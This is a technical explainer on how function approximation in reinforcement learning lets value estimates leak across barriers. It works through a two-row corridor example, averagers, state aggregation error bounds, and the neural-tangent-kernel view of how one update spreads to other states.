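# Generalisation errors across barriers in value learning: states that look close but are far apart in the dynamics

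## Values, generalisation and the corridor example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of its methods depend on estimating each state's value, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. ("Value learning" here means learning these estimates, not teaching a machine what people care about.) Most tasks have too many states for the agent to learn each value separately, so it must also use an estimate made in one state for similar states. Similar usually means close together, so the agent applies what it learns about one spot in a room, or one posture of a robot arm, to others nearby. This works unless a barrier separates them. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall may be a few centimetres apart even though getting from one to the other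 takes hundreds of steps, and a value learned on one side is then wrong on the other.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines it with four parts. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions, which are the things it can do. The third is the transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each move from one state to the next is called a transition. The fourth is the reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

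Rewards can arrive late, and the model needs a way to weigh them against early ones. It does so with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of everything the agent receives from some moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect on behaviour with a line of three cells and an exit at each end, one of which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the move into the rewarded exit has any value, so the agent has no guidance anywhere else. With γ = 1, every move is worth 1 except the one into the other exit, which ends the task with no reward. Every other move either collects the reward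 or leaves it within reach, so the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the best available value falls by a tenth for each extra step, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route.

The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state:

V(s) = E(G, starting in s and following π)

The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action together:

Q(s, a) = E(G, starting in s, taking a, then following π)

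An agent with the Q-function of the best policy can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Both functions have a recursive structure, which the Bellman equation expresses. For a fixed policy it reads

V(s) = E(r + γV(s′))

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. In words, a state is worth what the next step pays plus the discounted worth of the place where that step leads. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the equation takes the best action in place of the policy's action:

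V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γE(V(s′)) )

Murphy notes that the optimal value function is the only one that satisfies this second equation in every state. Its definition, which involves infinitely many future rewards, is therefore equivalent to a condition on single steps.

### Learning values from experience

If the agent knows the transition and reward functions, it can solve the Bellman equation directly. This is dynamic programming, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s. Usually the agent knows neither function and can learn only from its own experience.

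Monte Carlo estimation takes the definition of value at its word. The agent follows its policy to the end of an episode, adds up the discounted rewards that came after each state, and moves its estimate towards that total:

V(s) ← V(s) + η(G − V(s))

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. A rate of 1 replaces the old estimate with the new return, and a small rate averages over many returns.

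Temporal difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, does not wait for the end of the episode. After a single step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the agent's value estimate before the step and the estimate supported by what it observed during the step. Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, TD learning bases one estimate partly on another, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo returns are noisy because each one sums the effects of many chance events, and they require episodes that end. TD learning avoids both problems. It also converges to the correct values if every state has its own table entry and the learning rate is suitable.

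### Sharing values between states

A table with one value per state quickly becomes too large to store, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The board game Go has about 10^170 positions, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University. A robot arm with seven joints, each recorded to the nearest of a hundred angles, has 10^14 postures. A table also wastes experience, because the agent learns nothing about neighbouring states when it visits one.

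The remedy is a function approximator, a model with fewer free parameters than there are states. It can be a linear formula, a neural network or a rule that averages over stored examples. Because the values can no longer vary independently, learning about one state changes the estimates of others. This is intended, but it can also cause errors. In a table, each update changes only one state's estimate, whereas with an approximator, improving the estimate at one state can make the estimate at another worse. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this difficulty.

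Sharing value estimates between states should help because, as Kaelbling and colleagues expect, similar states in a large, smooth state space should have similar values and similar best actions. In tasks where the agent travels towards a reward, this follows from how quickly it can get from one state to another. Suppose it can get from A to B in k steps without penalty. From A, it can then go to B and collect whatever reward is available there, k steps late, so under the best policy A is worth at least γ^k times as much as B. If the trip back is equally short and also has no penalty, B is worth at least γ^k times as much as A. At γ = 0.9, the values of two such states one step apart therefore differ by at most a tenth of the larger value.

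The argument depends only on the number of steps. Coordinates matter only because, in open space, positions that are close together are also a few steps apart. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the coordinates or features of two states, ignoring obstacles. Temporal distance is the smallest expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. In a deterministic environment, it is the length of the shortest path. Function approximators generally use something like Euclidean distance because they receive coordinates as input. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, argue that what matters for generalisation is how well the distance reflects how quickly the agent can move between states. They warn that such a distance is not always easy to find, and give the example of a maze, where two points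 on opposite sides of a wall may be very close but many steps apart.

### The corridor

A small version of that maze has two rows of ten cells, one above the other, with a wall between them. The only opening is at the right-hand end, where the last cell of the lower row connects to the last cell of the upper row. The agent moves one cell per step. The goal is the upper-left cell, which has a fixed value of 1. No other cell gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent takes the shortest route, the Bellman equation makes each cell's value 0.9 times that of the next cell on the route, so a cell d steps from the goal has the value 0.9^d.

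The lower-left cell lies directly beneath the goal, one unit away in a straight line. To reach the goal, the agent must walk nine cells right, one up and nine left, 19 steps in all. The cell's true value is 0.9^19, or about 0.135.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, upper row | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.387 |
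| Value, lower row | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.206 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.349 |
| Steps between the two cells | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The lower-left cell has two neighbours at a Euclidean distance of one. The cell to its right is one step away and has nearly the same value, 0.150. The goal is 19 steps away and has more than seven times the lower-left cell's value. The coordinates do not show this difference. Along the lower row, value even rises with Euclidean distance from the goal. The lower-right cell is about nine units from the goal, compared with one for the lower-left cell, but has more than twice the value.

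The wall does the most harm at its left end, where the two cells of a column differ by 0.865. The difference is 0.450 in the fifth column and less than 0.04 at the right end, where the opening is. A barrier here means anything in the dynamics that makes the temporal distance between two states much larger than their Euclidean distance suggests, so the wall is a severe barrier on the left and weakens to nothing on the right. Leakage is the error in a value estimate that comes from values on the other side of a barrier. The term has a precedent in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), a study of "leakage propagation". The same requirement appears there in terms of input features: the approximator should not extrapolate between two states that look very similar but lie many steps apart.

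Larger mazes show the same pattern. Drummond (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning by Composing Solutions of Automatically Identified Subtasks*, trained a simulated robot to cross five connected rooms with a reward only at the goal. The learned value function fell exponentially with the remaining travel distance, and it was steepest along the walls because the robot had to travel further to get round them. In a two-room task, these steep slopes were clear after about 3,000 exploratory steps, although the values took about 200,000 to settle. Drummond's approximator divided the floor into small cells and learned a value for each, so it had little tendency to smooth out the difference in value across a wall.

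The two learning rules also learn at different speeds in the corridor. If every estimate except the goal's starts at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the values are stored in a table, Monte Carlo estimation gets all 19 values right after the agent walks once from the lower-left cell to the goal. TD learning gets only one right after that walk. It sets the cell next to the goal to 0.9 and leaves every other cell at 0, because each was updated from a neighbour whose estimate was still 0. The second walk sets the cell before it to 0.81, and the lower-left cell gets its correct value only on the nineteenth. TD learning is slower here because its advantage appears only when outcomes vary and the agent's paths cross.

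### Merging paths of experience

Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, explain that advantage in a way that also covers function approximation. They use Cliff World, a standard grid task in which the agent walks along the edge of a cliff towards a goal and sometimes falls off. In a simple case with negligible discounting, two walks cross at one cell. The first ends at the goal with a return of 1, and the second goes over the edge with a return of −1. Monte Carlo estimation gives the crossing cell the average, 0, but the cells before it keep the return of their own walk, 1 on one approach and −1 on the other. An agent at the crossing could go on to either ending, whichever way it came, so this difference only reflects which approach each walk happened to take. TD learning removes the difference because the cells before the crossing take their value from the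 crossing cell, and with enough updates both approaches arrive at 0.

Written out, a Monte Carlo target is the sum of the rewards on the path the agent actually took:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If one replaces V(s′) in the TD target by what it is itself an average of, and repeats this for each later state, the target becomes

r₀ + γE(r₁) + γ²E(E(r₂)) + …

The first expectation is over all paths that cross the current one, the second is over all paths that cross those, and so on. Two walks that cross once make four possible paths, and TD learning averages over all four, while Monte Carlo estimation uses only the two real ones. There are always at least as many possible paths as real ones, and an average over more paths is less noisy. Greydanus and Olah give this as part of the reason TD learning tends to do better than Monte Carlo estimation when the values are stored in a table.

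Function approximation extends the merging from paths that cross to paths that pass near each other. If two walks come within a cell of one another, an approximator that shares values between neighbouring cells partly merges them. The agent can then learn even more from the same experience, provided that the states treated as near are also close in the dynamics. The article's example is a Euclidean averager, which estimates a state's value from stored values at the states closest to it in a straight line. This works well in the ordinary Cliff World because the Euclidean distance between two states correlates strongly with the probability that the agent will move from one to the other.

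Greydanus and Olah then add one long barrier to the grid. Walks above and below the barrier now run side by side with no way across, but the averager still merges them. In effect, this adds a path through the barrier to the agent's experience. In the corridor, that path would run straight up from the lower-left cell to the goal, taking one step instead of 19. Both Monte Carlo and TD estimates go wrong, TD estimates by much more. The article uses diagrams and an interactive grid but reports no error figures, so it shows how the error arises but not how large it is in practice.

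### Barriers without walls

A barrier can lie in an abstract state space and need not look like a wall. Drummond's example is a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. The arm's state is its pair of joint angles, and each action turns one or both joints by a small amount. On a plot of the two angles, the state is a single point, and moving the arm moves that point much as a robot moves around a room.

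On the chart, a small object within the arm's reach blocks every pair of angles at which some part of the arm would touch it. Once the straightened arm has swung into the object, it can stay in contact as the shoulder keeps turning, provided the elbow bends the opposite way in rough proportion. The blocked pairs therefore form a long thin strip, which acts as a wall on the chart. Two postures on either side of the strip differ by a few degrees at each joint, but the arm may have to fold up and swing round to get from one to the other. The value function that Drummond's agent learned for this task is steep along the strip, as the value function for the maze was along the walls. Only small objects near the edge of the arm's reach produce a straight strip; larger ones produce more complicated shapes.

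Nobody can draw the chart for an arm with more joints, but Euclidean distance is still an easy default. *Generation of Geodesics with Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning to Predict Midpoints* (2024) includes a planning task for the Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, next to a wall. The state is the list of seven joint angles, the metric is Euclidean, and a posture is unsafe if any segment of the arm passes through the wall. The metric does not account for the wall, so postures with the arm just to the left and just to the right of it are close, however long the safe movement between them.

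Value can also change sharply between states that no detour separates. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, studied the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They held the cart's position and both velocities at zero, varied the pole's angle over 10,000 closely spaced settings, and computed the true Q-value at each by running the policy forward in the exact simulator. Even without noise, neighbouring angles often had very different values, and a neural network fitted to samples of these values learned roughly a local average. When the true values were used as training targets, which removes bootstrapping, still only 28% of training rounds on average produced a policy that balanced the pole reliably. The failure resembles leakage, because similar inputs share values they should not. But here two nearly identical angles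 differ in value because of what the policy goes on to do from each, and the agent need not make a long journey between them, so a distance based on travel time would not necessarily separate them.

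## Averagers: methods that average the values of neighbouring states

The Euclidean averager that fails in Cliff World belongs to a family of function approximators simple enough to analyse completely. An averager keeps target values at a limited set of stored states and estimates the value of any state s by averaging them:

V(s) = Σⱼ w(s, j) y(j)

Here y(j) is the target value at stored state j, and w(s, j) is the weight of that target in the estimate for s. The weights are nonnegative, add up to 1 for each s, and stay fixed while the targets change. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applies the same formula to Q-values, with a separate average for each action.

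Several common methods fit this definition and differ only in their weights. In k-nearest-neighbour averaging, the k stored states closest to s get a weight of 1/k each and all others get 0. Normalised kernel smoothing gives every stored state a score that falls with its distance from s, then divides each score by the sum of the scores to get the weights. Grid interpolation uses the corners of the grid square that contains s. If s lies a fraction x of the way across the square and a fraction y of the way up, the four corners get the weights (1 − x)(1 − y), x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and xy, which add up to 1.

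State aggregation divides the states into groups and gives each group a single value, the average of the targets at some or all of its members. States can be grouped by features rather than location. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) describes each Tetris position by the height of the wall of bricks and the number of holes in it. A table with one value for each combination of these features gives the same value to all positions with the same height and number of holes, even if their bricks are arranged differently.

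A straight line fitted by least squares is not an averager, because it can give some targets negative weight. Raising the target at one end tilts the line and can lower the estimate at the other.

### Fitted value iteration

Fitted value iteration combines an approximator with dynamic programming. It starts from arbitrary values and alternates between two steps. The first is the Bellman backup, which computes a new target at each stored state:

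y(j) = maxₐ ( R(j, a) + γE(V(s′)) )

The next state s′ might not be a stored state, so the algorithm computes V(s′) by averaging the old targets. The second step, the fit, puts the new targets into the averaging formula, which changes the estimate at every state. If T stands for the backup and M for the averaging, one round replaces V with M(T(V)). The algorithm repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

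Repeated rounds of backing up values and fitting them may never converge if the approximator is unsuitable. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with two states and no costs or rewards, so both true values are 0. The first state always leads to the second, which leads only to itself. The approximator has one parameter, u, and estimates the values as u and 2u, so it can represent the true values exactly by setting u to 0. Each backup produces the target 2γu for both states, and the least-squares fit to these targets multiplies u by 6γ/5. At γ = 0.9 that is a factor of 1.08, so any initial error grows by 8% per round without limit. The error grows because the fit extrapolates, setting the second state's value further from 0 than its target.

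### Why averaging converges

An averager cannot extrapolate, because an average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it. This is enough to guarantee convergence. Take any two value functions U and V, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state. After averaging, their difference at a state s is

|Σⱼ w(s, j) (U(j) − V(j))| ≤ Σⱼ w(s, j) |U(j) − V(j)| ≤ D

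The first inequality holds because the weights are not negative, and the second because they add up to 1. Averaging therefore never increases the largest difference between two value functions, a property called non-expansion in the maximum norm.

The Bellman backup shrinks the largest difference, D, between two value functions U and V. For any one action, the backups of U and V contain the same reward and differ only in the discounted value of the next state, so they differ by at most γD. The values of the best actions therefore also differ by at most γD. Averaging does not increase this difference, so after one round of backup and averaging the two value functions are at most γD apart. It follows that exactly one value function stays the same from round to round, and that the algorithm converges to it from any starting point. At γ = 0.9, the remaining distance falls below 1% of its initial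 size within 44 rounds.

Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a wide class of approximators, including k-nearest-neighbour averaging, by checking whether they expand or contract differences. *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, also by Gordon, shows that the guarantee does not extend to sarsa, a form of TD learning that updates Q-values while the agent acts on them. In its counterexample, the agent chooses between two paths whose last steps cost 1 and 2, and state aggregation forces those two steps to share an estimate. Whichever path looks better gets more visits and pulls the shared estimate towards its cost. Because the states at the start of the two paths also share a value, neither path looks better for long, and the shared estimate oscillates forever, even if the learning rate shrinks to zero. If the exploration policy is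 fixed, visit frequencies no longer depend on the estimates, and sarsa converges with suitable learning rates.

### An exact solution to a different environment

Gordon's *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* also explains what fitted value iteration converges to: the approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for another. Substituting the averaging formula into the backup shows why:

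y(j) = maxₐ ( R(j, a) + γE( Σₖ w(s′, k) y(k) ) )

The weights w(s′, k) are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. On that reading, the agent takes action a in state j and arrives at s′ as usual, and the environment then moves it to stored state k with probability w(s′, k). The equation is an ordinary Bellman equation for an environment that contains only the stored states, with the transition probabilities

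P(k | j, a) = Σₛ′ T(j, a, s′) w(s′, k)

With an averager, fitted value iteration finds the exact optimal values for a problem in which the environment moves the agent to a nearby stored state after every step.

In open space such shifts do little harm, because neighbouring values are similar. But if the averager gives positive weight to a stored state on the far side of a wall, its values are correct for an environment in which the agent has a chance of passing through that wall.

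*DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explicitly constructs such an altered environment from a fixed set of recorded transitions. To estimate the effect of an action in a given state, it looks at the recorded states where the agent took that action and uses the k nearest by Euclidean distance. In the simplest version, each of the k recorded outcomes has probability 1/k. In the corridor, the nearest records for moving left from the second lower cell include a left move from the cell directly above it. That move ended at the goal, so the constructed environment gives the agent in the lower row a chance of reaching the goal in one step.

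### Pushing the wall

In the two-row corridor, the lower-left cell, just beneath the goal, has a true value of 0.135. Suppose every cell is a stored state and each fitted value is a weighted average, with weight 0.9 on the cell itself and 0.1 on the cell opposite, except that the goal's value stays at 1. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is.

Let v be the fitted value of the lower-left cell. If the agent's best action there is to push the wall, the backup gives 0.9v, because the agent gets no reward and is still in the same cell one step later. The fit then takes nine tenths of this target and one tenth of the goal's:

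v = 0.9 × 0.9v + 0.1 × 1

v = 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.526

This is almost four times the true value. The calculation assumed that pushing the wall is the best action. The only alternative is to move right. The cell on the right has a fitted value of 0.516, the sum of 0.9 times its own target (0.9 × 0.526, from moving back left) and 0.1 times the target of the cell above it (0.9, from moving left into the goal). Moving right is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.516, or 0.465, which is less than the 0.9 × 0.526, or 0.474, from pushing the wall. Continuing the same calculation along both rows gives the full solution.

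| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value, upper row | 1 | 0.857 | 0.741 | 0.645 | 0.564 | 0.496 | 0.439 | 0.389 | 0.346 | 0.308 |
| Fitted value, lower row | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.437 | 0.405 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| True value, lower row | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.206 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.349 |

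In the lower row, true value rises towards the opening on the right, but fitted value rises towards the dead end on the left. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, therefore moves left from every lower cell and then pushes against the wall forever. It moves left even from the lower-right cell, next to the opening, because the cell to the left has a fitted value of 0.311 and the cell above has 0.308. The agent never reaches the goal from any of the ten lower cells, so its actual return from each is 0.

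The same policy is optimal in the altered environment, where each push has a one-in-ten chance of taking the agent through the wall. The agent therefore gets through after ten pushes on average, compared with 19 steps for the walk. If all values except the goal's start at 0, the leak raises the lower-left cell's estimate to 0.1 in the first round and 0.181 in the second. The goal's value would take 19 rounds to reach that cell by the real route.

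### How large the error can be

Convergence does not limit this error, because it only guarantees that the algorithm solves the altered environment. The accuracy depends on how well the averager can represent the true values. Let V* be the true value function, V̂ the solution that the algorithm finds, and ε the largest change that averaging makes to V* at any state. The Bellman backup leaves V* unchanged, so the largest difference between V̂ and V* is at most the sum of two parts. One is the difference between the results of a full round applied to V̂ and to V*, which is at most γ times their original difference. The other is ε. Solving for the difference gives

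largest error ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

In the corridor, ε is a tenth of the difference in value between the goal and the lower-left cell, or 0.0865, so the bound is 0.865. The actual error in the lower-left cell is 0.391, more than four times the error from averaging the true values once.

For state aggregation, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the error using e, the largest difference in true value between two states in the same group. The error in the estimates is at most e/(1 − γ), and the return of the greedy policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2γe/(1 − γ)². Both bounds are tight, because an example reaches them exactly. If all states in each group have the same true value, the error is zero, whichever members the algorithm uses to compute the averages. Sharing a value is therefore harmful only when the states' true values differ, regardless of how close the states are to each other.

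Merging the two cells of each corridor column puts the goal, worth 1, in the same group as the lower-left cell, worth 0.135. The error bound is then 0.865/0.1 = 8.65, which is useless because no value in the corridor exceeds 1. With equal weights, that group's actual value w satisfies w = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9w, so w is 0.909 and the lower-left cell's estimate is too high by 0.774. Merging neighbours along each row instead would give groups whose values differ by at most 0.1. Even then the bound is 1, so it helps to rank groupings but gives little information about the size of the error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the wide margin distressing, though they expect real applications rarely to come near the worst case.

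Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, showed that the bound on the policy's loss cannot be tightened in general, using an example that resembles the wall. Values in the example are costs, so the agent prefers low ones. In one state, the agent can leave for free or stay and pay a fee. The aggregation merges that state with many low-cost states that the agent almost never reaches, and merges the free exit with many high-cost ones. The agent therefore stays and pays the fee at every step. With γ = 0.9, and groups whose best shared values are wrong by at most 1, the fee can be almost 36 per step before leaving looks better.

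The weights inside each group also matter. Van Roy proved a stronger bound on the loss for solutions that weight each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. When γ is close to 1, this bound is smaller by a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99. TD learning applies such weights implicitly, because it updates the states that the agent visits. But the weights depend on the policy, which itself depends on values computed with those weights. A solution may not exist, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one in general.

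Shrestha and colleagues tested on the cart-pole task whether an averager that converges also behaves well. They gave it the true four-dimensional state and 100,000 recorded transitions, and had it copy the outcome of the nearest record. The resulting policy was extremely poor on all three datasets. This shows that an agent planning in the altered environment can exploit errors there, much as the corridor agent exploits the leaky wall. Cart-pole has no wall, however, so the result does not measure leakage through a barrier.

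They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the distance between a state and the records used in its place. Policies improved greatly, and the results varied little across a wide range of penalty sizes. The penalty discourages the agent from relying on distant records, but a record just across a thin wall is close. In the corridor, the cell opposite would incur the same penalty as the next cell along the row.

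### Finer grids and narrower kernels

The leak comes from weight on the far side of the wall, so reducing that weight reduces the error in the corridor. If the opposite cell's weight is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the lower-left cell's fitted value is about 0.16, close to the true 0.135, and the greedy policy takes the correct route from every cell. At a weight of 0.03, an agent that starts in the right half of the lower row walks round the wall, but one that starts at the left end still pushes against the wall and never reaches the goal.

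A narrower kernel makes this change easily. If we count only the two cells of a column, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.48 cells gives the opposite cell a weight of 0.1, and a width of 0.33 cells gives it 0.01. But the kernel depends only on distance, so it reduces the weight of the next cell along the row by just as much, and sharing with that cell was the reason to use an averager. Stretching the vertical axis would separate the two rows without this loss, but only because the wall is straight and runs along the other axis. It would also separate the two cells at the opening, which are one step apart in the dynamics.

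Narrower averages are also noisier when outcomes are random. Shrestha and colleagues' performance bound has a distance term and a noise term. The distance term grows with the average distance to the k nearest records, multiplied by the rate at which Q-values, computed by looking one step ahead, can change with distance. The noise term comes from randomness in the recorded outcomes and shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Using more neighbours therefore reduces the noise but brings in records from further away. When there is a wall, a step that earns a reward on one side may earn nothing from almost the same position on the other. The rate of change is then very large, which increases the distance term.

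More data allows an averager to use closer neighbours without adding noise. In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ormoneit and Sen (2002) proved that their kernel method converges to the optimal policy as data accumulate, a guarantee that neural networks lack. They also found that with limited data, the method's systematic error, or bias, is typically larger than in a comparable regression problem, where the targets do not depend on the estimates. Convergence proofs of this type generally assume that an action's effects change continuously with the state. A thin wall violates this assumption because nearly identical positions on either side of it lead to different places.

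The thickness of the wall determines how fine the resolution must be. A grid cell that the wall cuts in half gives both sides equal weight in its average, however small the cell is. Averaging across the wall stops only when no cell contains reachable states on both sides, either because the cell boundaries follow the wall or because the cells are smaller than the gap between the two reachable regions. For a mobile robot, this gap is at least as wide as the robot, because its centre must stay at least one radius from the wall on each side. For an arm that must avoid a small object, the strip of blocked joint angles can be much thinner.

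The number of stored states grows quickly with the resolution. If the gap is a twentieth of the range of each coordinate, a uniform grid fine enough to resolve it has 20² = 400 cells in two dimensions and 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, for an arm with seven joints. An averager could use small cells only near barriers, but this requires locating the barriers first.

Grouping states by their true values would avoid the problem at any resolution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that if the states in each group have values within a narrow band, aggregation can represent the value function to within the width of that band, however the states are arranged in space. But, as they acknowledge, forming such groups requires the values that the algorithm is trying to compute.

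## Linear models and neural networks: how one update changes other states

An averager's weights show directly which states share values. Most agents use a linear model or a neural network, which has no such weights. These models store the whole value function in one set of parameters, so the amount of error that crosses a wall depends on how much the estimates on its two sides rely on the same parameters.

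### The similarity term

Let θ be the list of parameters and V(s) the estimate they produce at state s. When the agent updates s, it computes an error δ, the target minus the current estimate. A gradient step then changes every parameter in proportion to its influence on V(s):

θ ← θ + ηδ∇V(s)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇V(s) lists how fast V(s) changes with each parameter. The new parameters also change the estimate at any other state s′. For a small step, that change is the inner product of ∇V(s′) with the change in θ, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries:

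change in V(s′) ≈ η × δ × (∇V(s′) · ∇V(s))

The step size and the error are the same for every s′, so only the last factor, the similarity term, determines how the update at s spreads to other states. This term is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. Unlike an averager's weight, it can be negative, in which case raising the estimate at s lowers the estimate at s′.

In a linear model, V(s) = φ(s) · θ, where φ(s) is a list of features computed from the state by a fixed rule. The gradient is φ(s), so the similarity term is φ(s′) · φ(s). This term never changes, so the formula is exact. For a neural network, the inner product of the two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel, and the formula is only approximate because the gradients shift as the parameters change. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) derive the same formula for Q-values in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias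 of Neural Value Approximation*.

### One update at the wall

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0, except the goal's fixed value of 1. The agent steps left from the second upper cell into the goal, which gives a target of 0.9, the correct value. If the step size moves this cell's estimate exactly to 0.9, every other estimate moves to 0.9 × k(s′, s) / k(s, s), where k is the similarity term. Four common models spread this correct update differently.

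The simplest polynomial model fits a plane. Its features are 1, x and y, where x and y are a cell's column and row, measured in cells from the middle of the corridor. The similarity of cells (x, y) and (x′, y′) is then 1 + xx′ + yy′.

Radial basis functions are bumps around fixed centres. Each feature is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance from the state to the centre and σ is the width of the bump. The example has one centre in every cell and a width of one cell.

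Tile coding lays several overlapping grids, called tilings, over the state space. Each tile is a feature that is 1 for states inside the tile and 0 for all others, so the similarity of two states is the number of tilings in which they share a tile. The example has four tilings of 2×2-cell tiles. One is unshifted, and the others are shifted by one cell horizontally, vertically or both.

The last model is a very wide neural network with one hidden layer. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, give a formula for the kernel of infinitely wide networks. For one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, it simplifies to

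k = (1 − α/π) cos α + sin α / 2π

where α is the angle between the two inputs in radians. In the example, each input consists of the cell's coordinates divided by 4.5 and a constant 1, all scaled to length 1.

| Estimate after the update | Next cell in the upper row | Cell across the wall | Lower-right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.667 | 0.867 | −1.000 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.707 | 0.798 | 0.000 |
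| Tile coding | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.000 |
| Wide neural network | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.199 |
| True value | 0.810 | 0.150 | 0.349 |

None of the four models distinguishes the next cell in the row, which is one step away, from the cell across the wall, which is 17 steps away. The plane also tilts, which lowers the value of the lower-right cell to −1, although no cell in the corridor has a negative true value. This effect depends on the scale of the coordinates. If they were divided by 4.5, the same update would raise the lower-right cell's value to 0.117.

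Narrower bumps have the same drawback as narrower kernels in an averager. At a width of half a cell, the update raises the cell across the wall to 0.239 and the next cell in the row to 0.235. Tile coding allows tiles of any shape. Tiles two cells wide and one cell high would keep the next cell in the row at 0.450 and leave the cell across the wall at 0. But they would also prevent generalisation between the two cells at the opening, and the designer has to know where the wall is.

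Xu, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *Boundary-Aware Value Function Generation for Safe Stochastic Motion Planning* that kernel methods and neural networks blur the value function at the edges of obstacles, where the true function can be steep or even jump. Their planner divides the robot's space into a mesh and builds the value function from pieces that each span only a few mesh elements. It imposes the correct values along the obstacles. For state variables that obstacles do not restrict, such as velocity, it can use smooth kernels to save computation. A ground vehicle using this planner moved safely in all their real-world trials. The method needs a map of the obstacles and a model of the robot's motion, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

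### Why a new network treats close inputs alike

The hidden units in the example network are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum of the input's components and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes to the similarity of two inputs only if it is active at both. With random initial weights, a fraction 1 − α/π of the units active at one input are also active at the other. For the two cells in the second column, α is about 10 degrees, so the fraction is 94%. The random weights contain no information about the wall, so the network starts with high similarity across it.

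The network's width determines whether training can change this. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant throughout TD training. Such a network can learn different values for the two sides, but updating the value on one side always changes the value on the other by the same proportion.

Networks of finite width can change their features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, compared a TD step that updates all of a network's weights with one that updates only the output layer. They constructed tasks whose targets depend on squares and products of the input coordinates, and proved that the full step aligns the hidden features with this pattern. It also makes the estimates respond to the pattern 2(d + 1) times as strongly as the output-layer step does, where d is the number of coordinates.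 The result shows that TD learning can reshape a network's features, but it does not show that TD learning will separate the sides of a wall, because the tasks are smooth and have no barriers.

### Wrong policies on simple tasks

Fitted value iteration always converges with averagers, but it may not with linear models and neural networks, because an update can also raise the estimates that later targets depend on. Yang and colleagues quote a condition from Achiam and colleagues (2019) that rules out divergence if the agent updates all state-action pairs equally often with a small enough step size. It requires that, for each pair, the absolute values of its similarities to all other pairs sum to at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of its similarity to itself. This limit is about 5% at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.99. In the wide network above, a single neighbouring cell already reaches 96%. The condition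 is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still converge when it fails.

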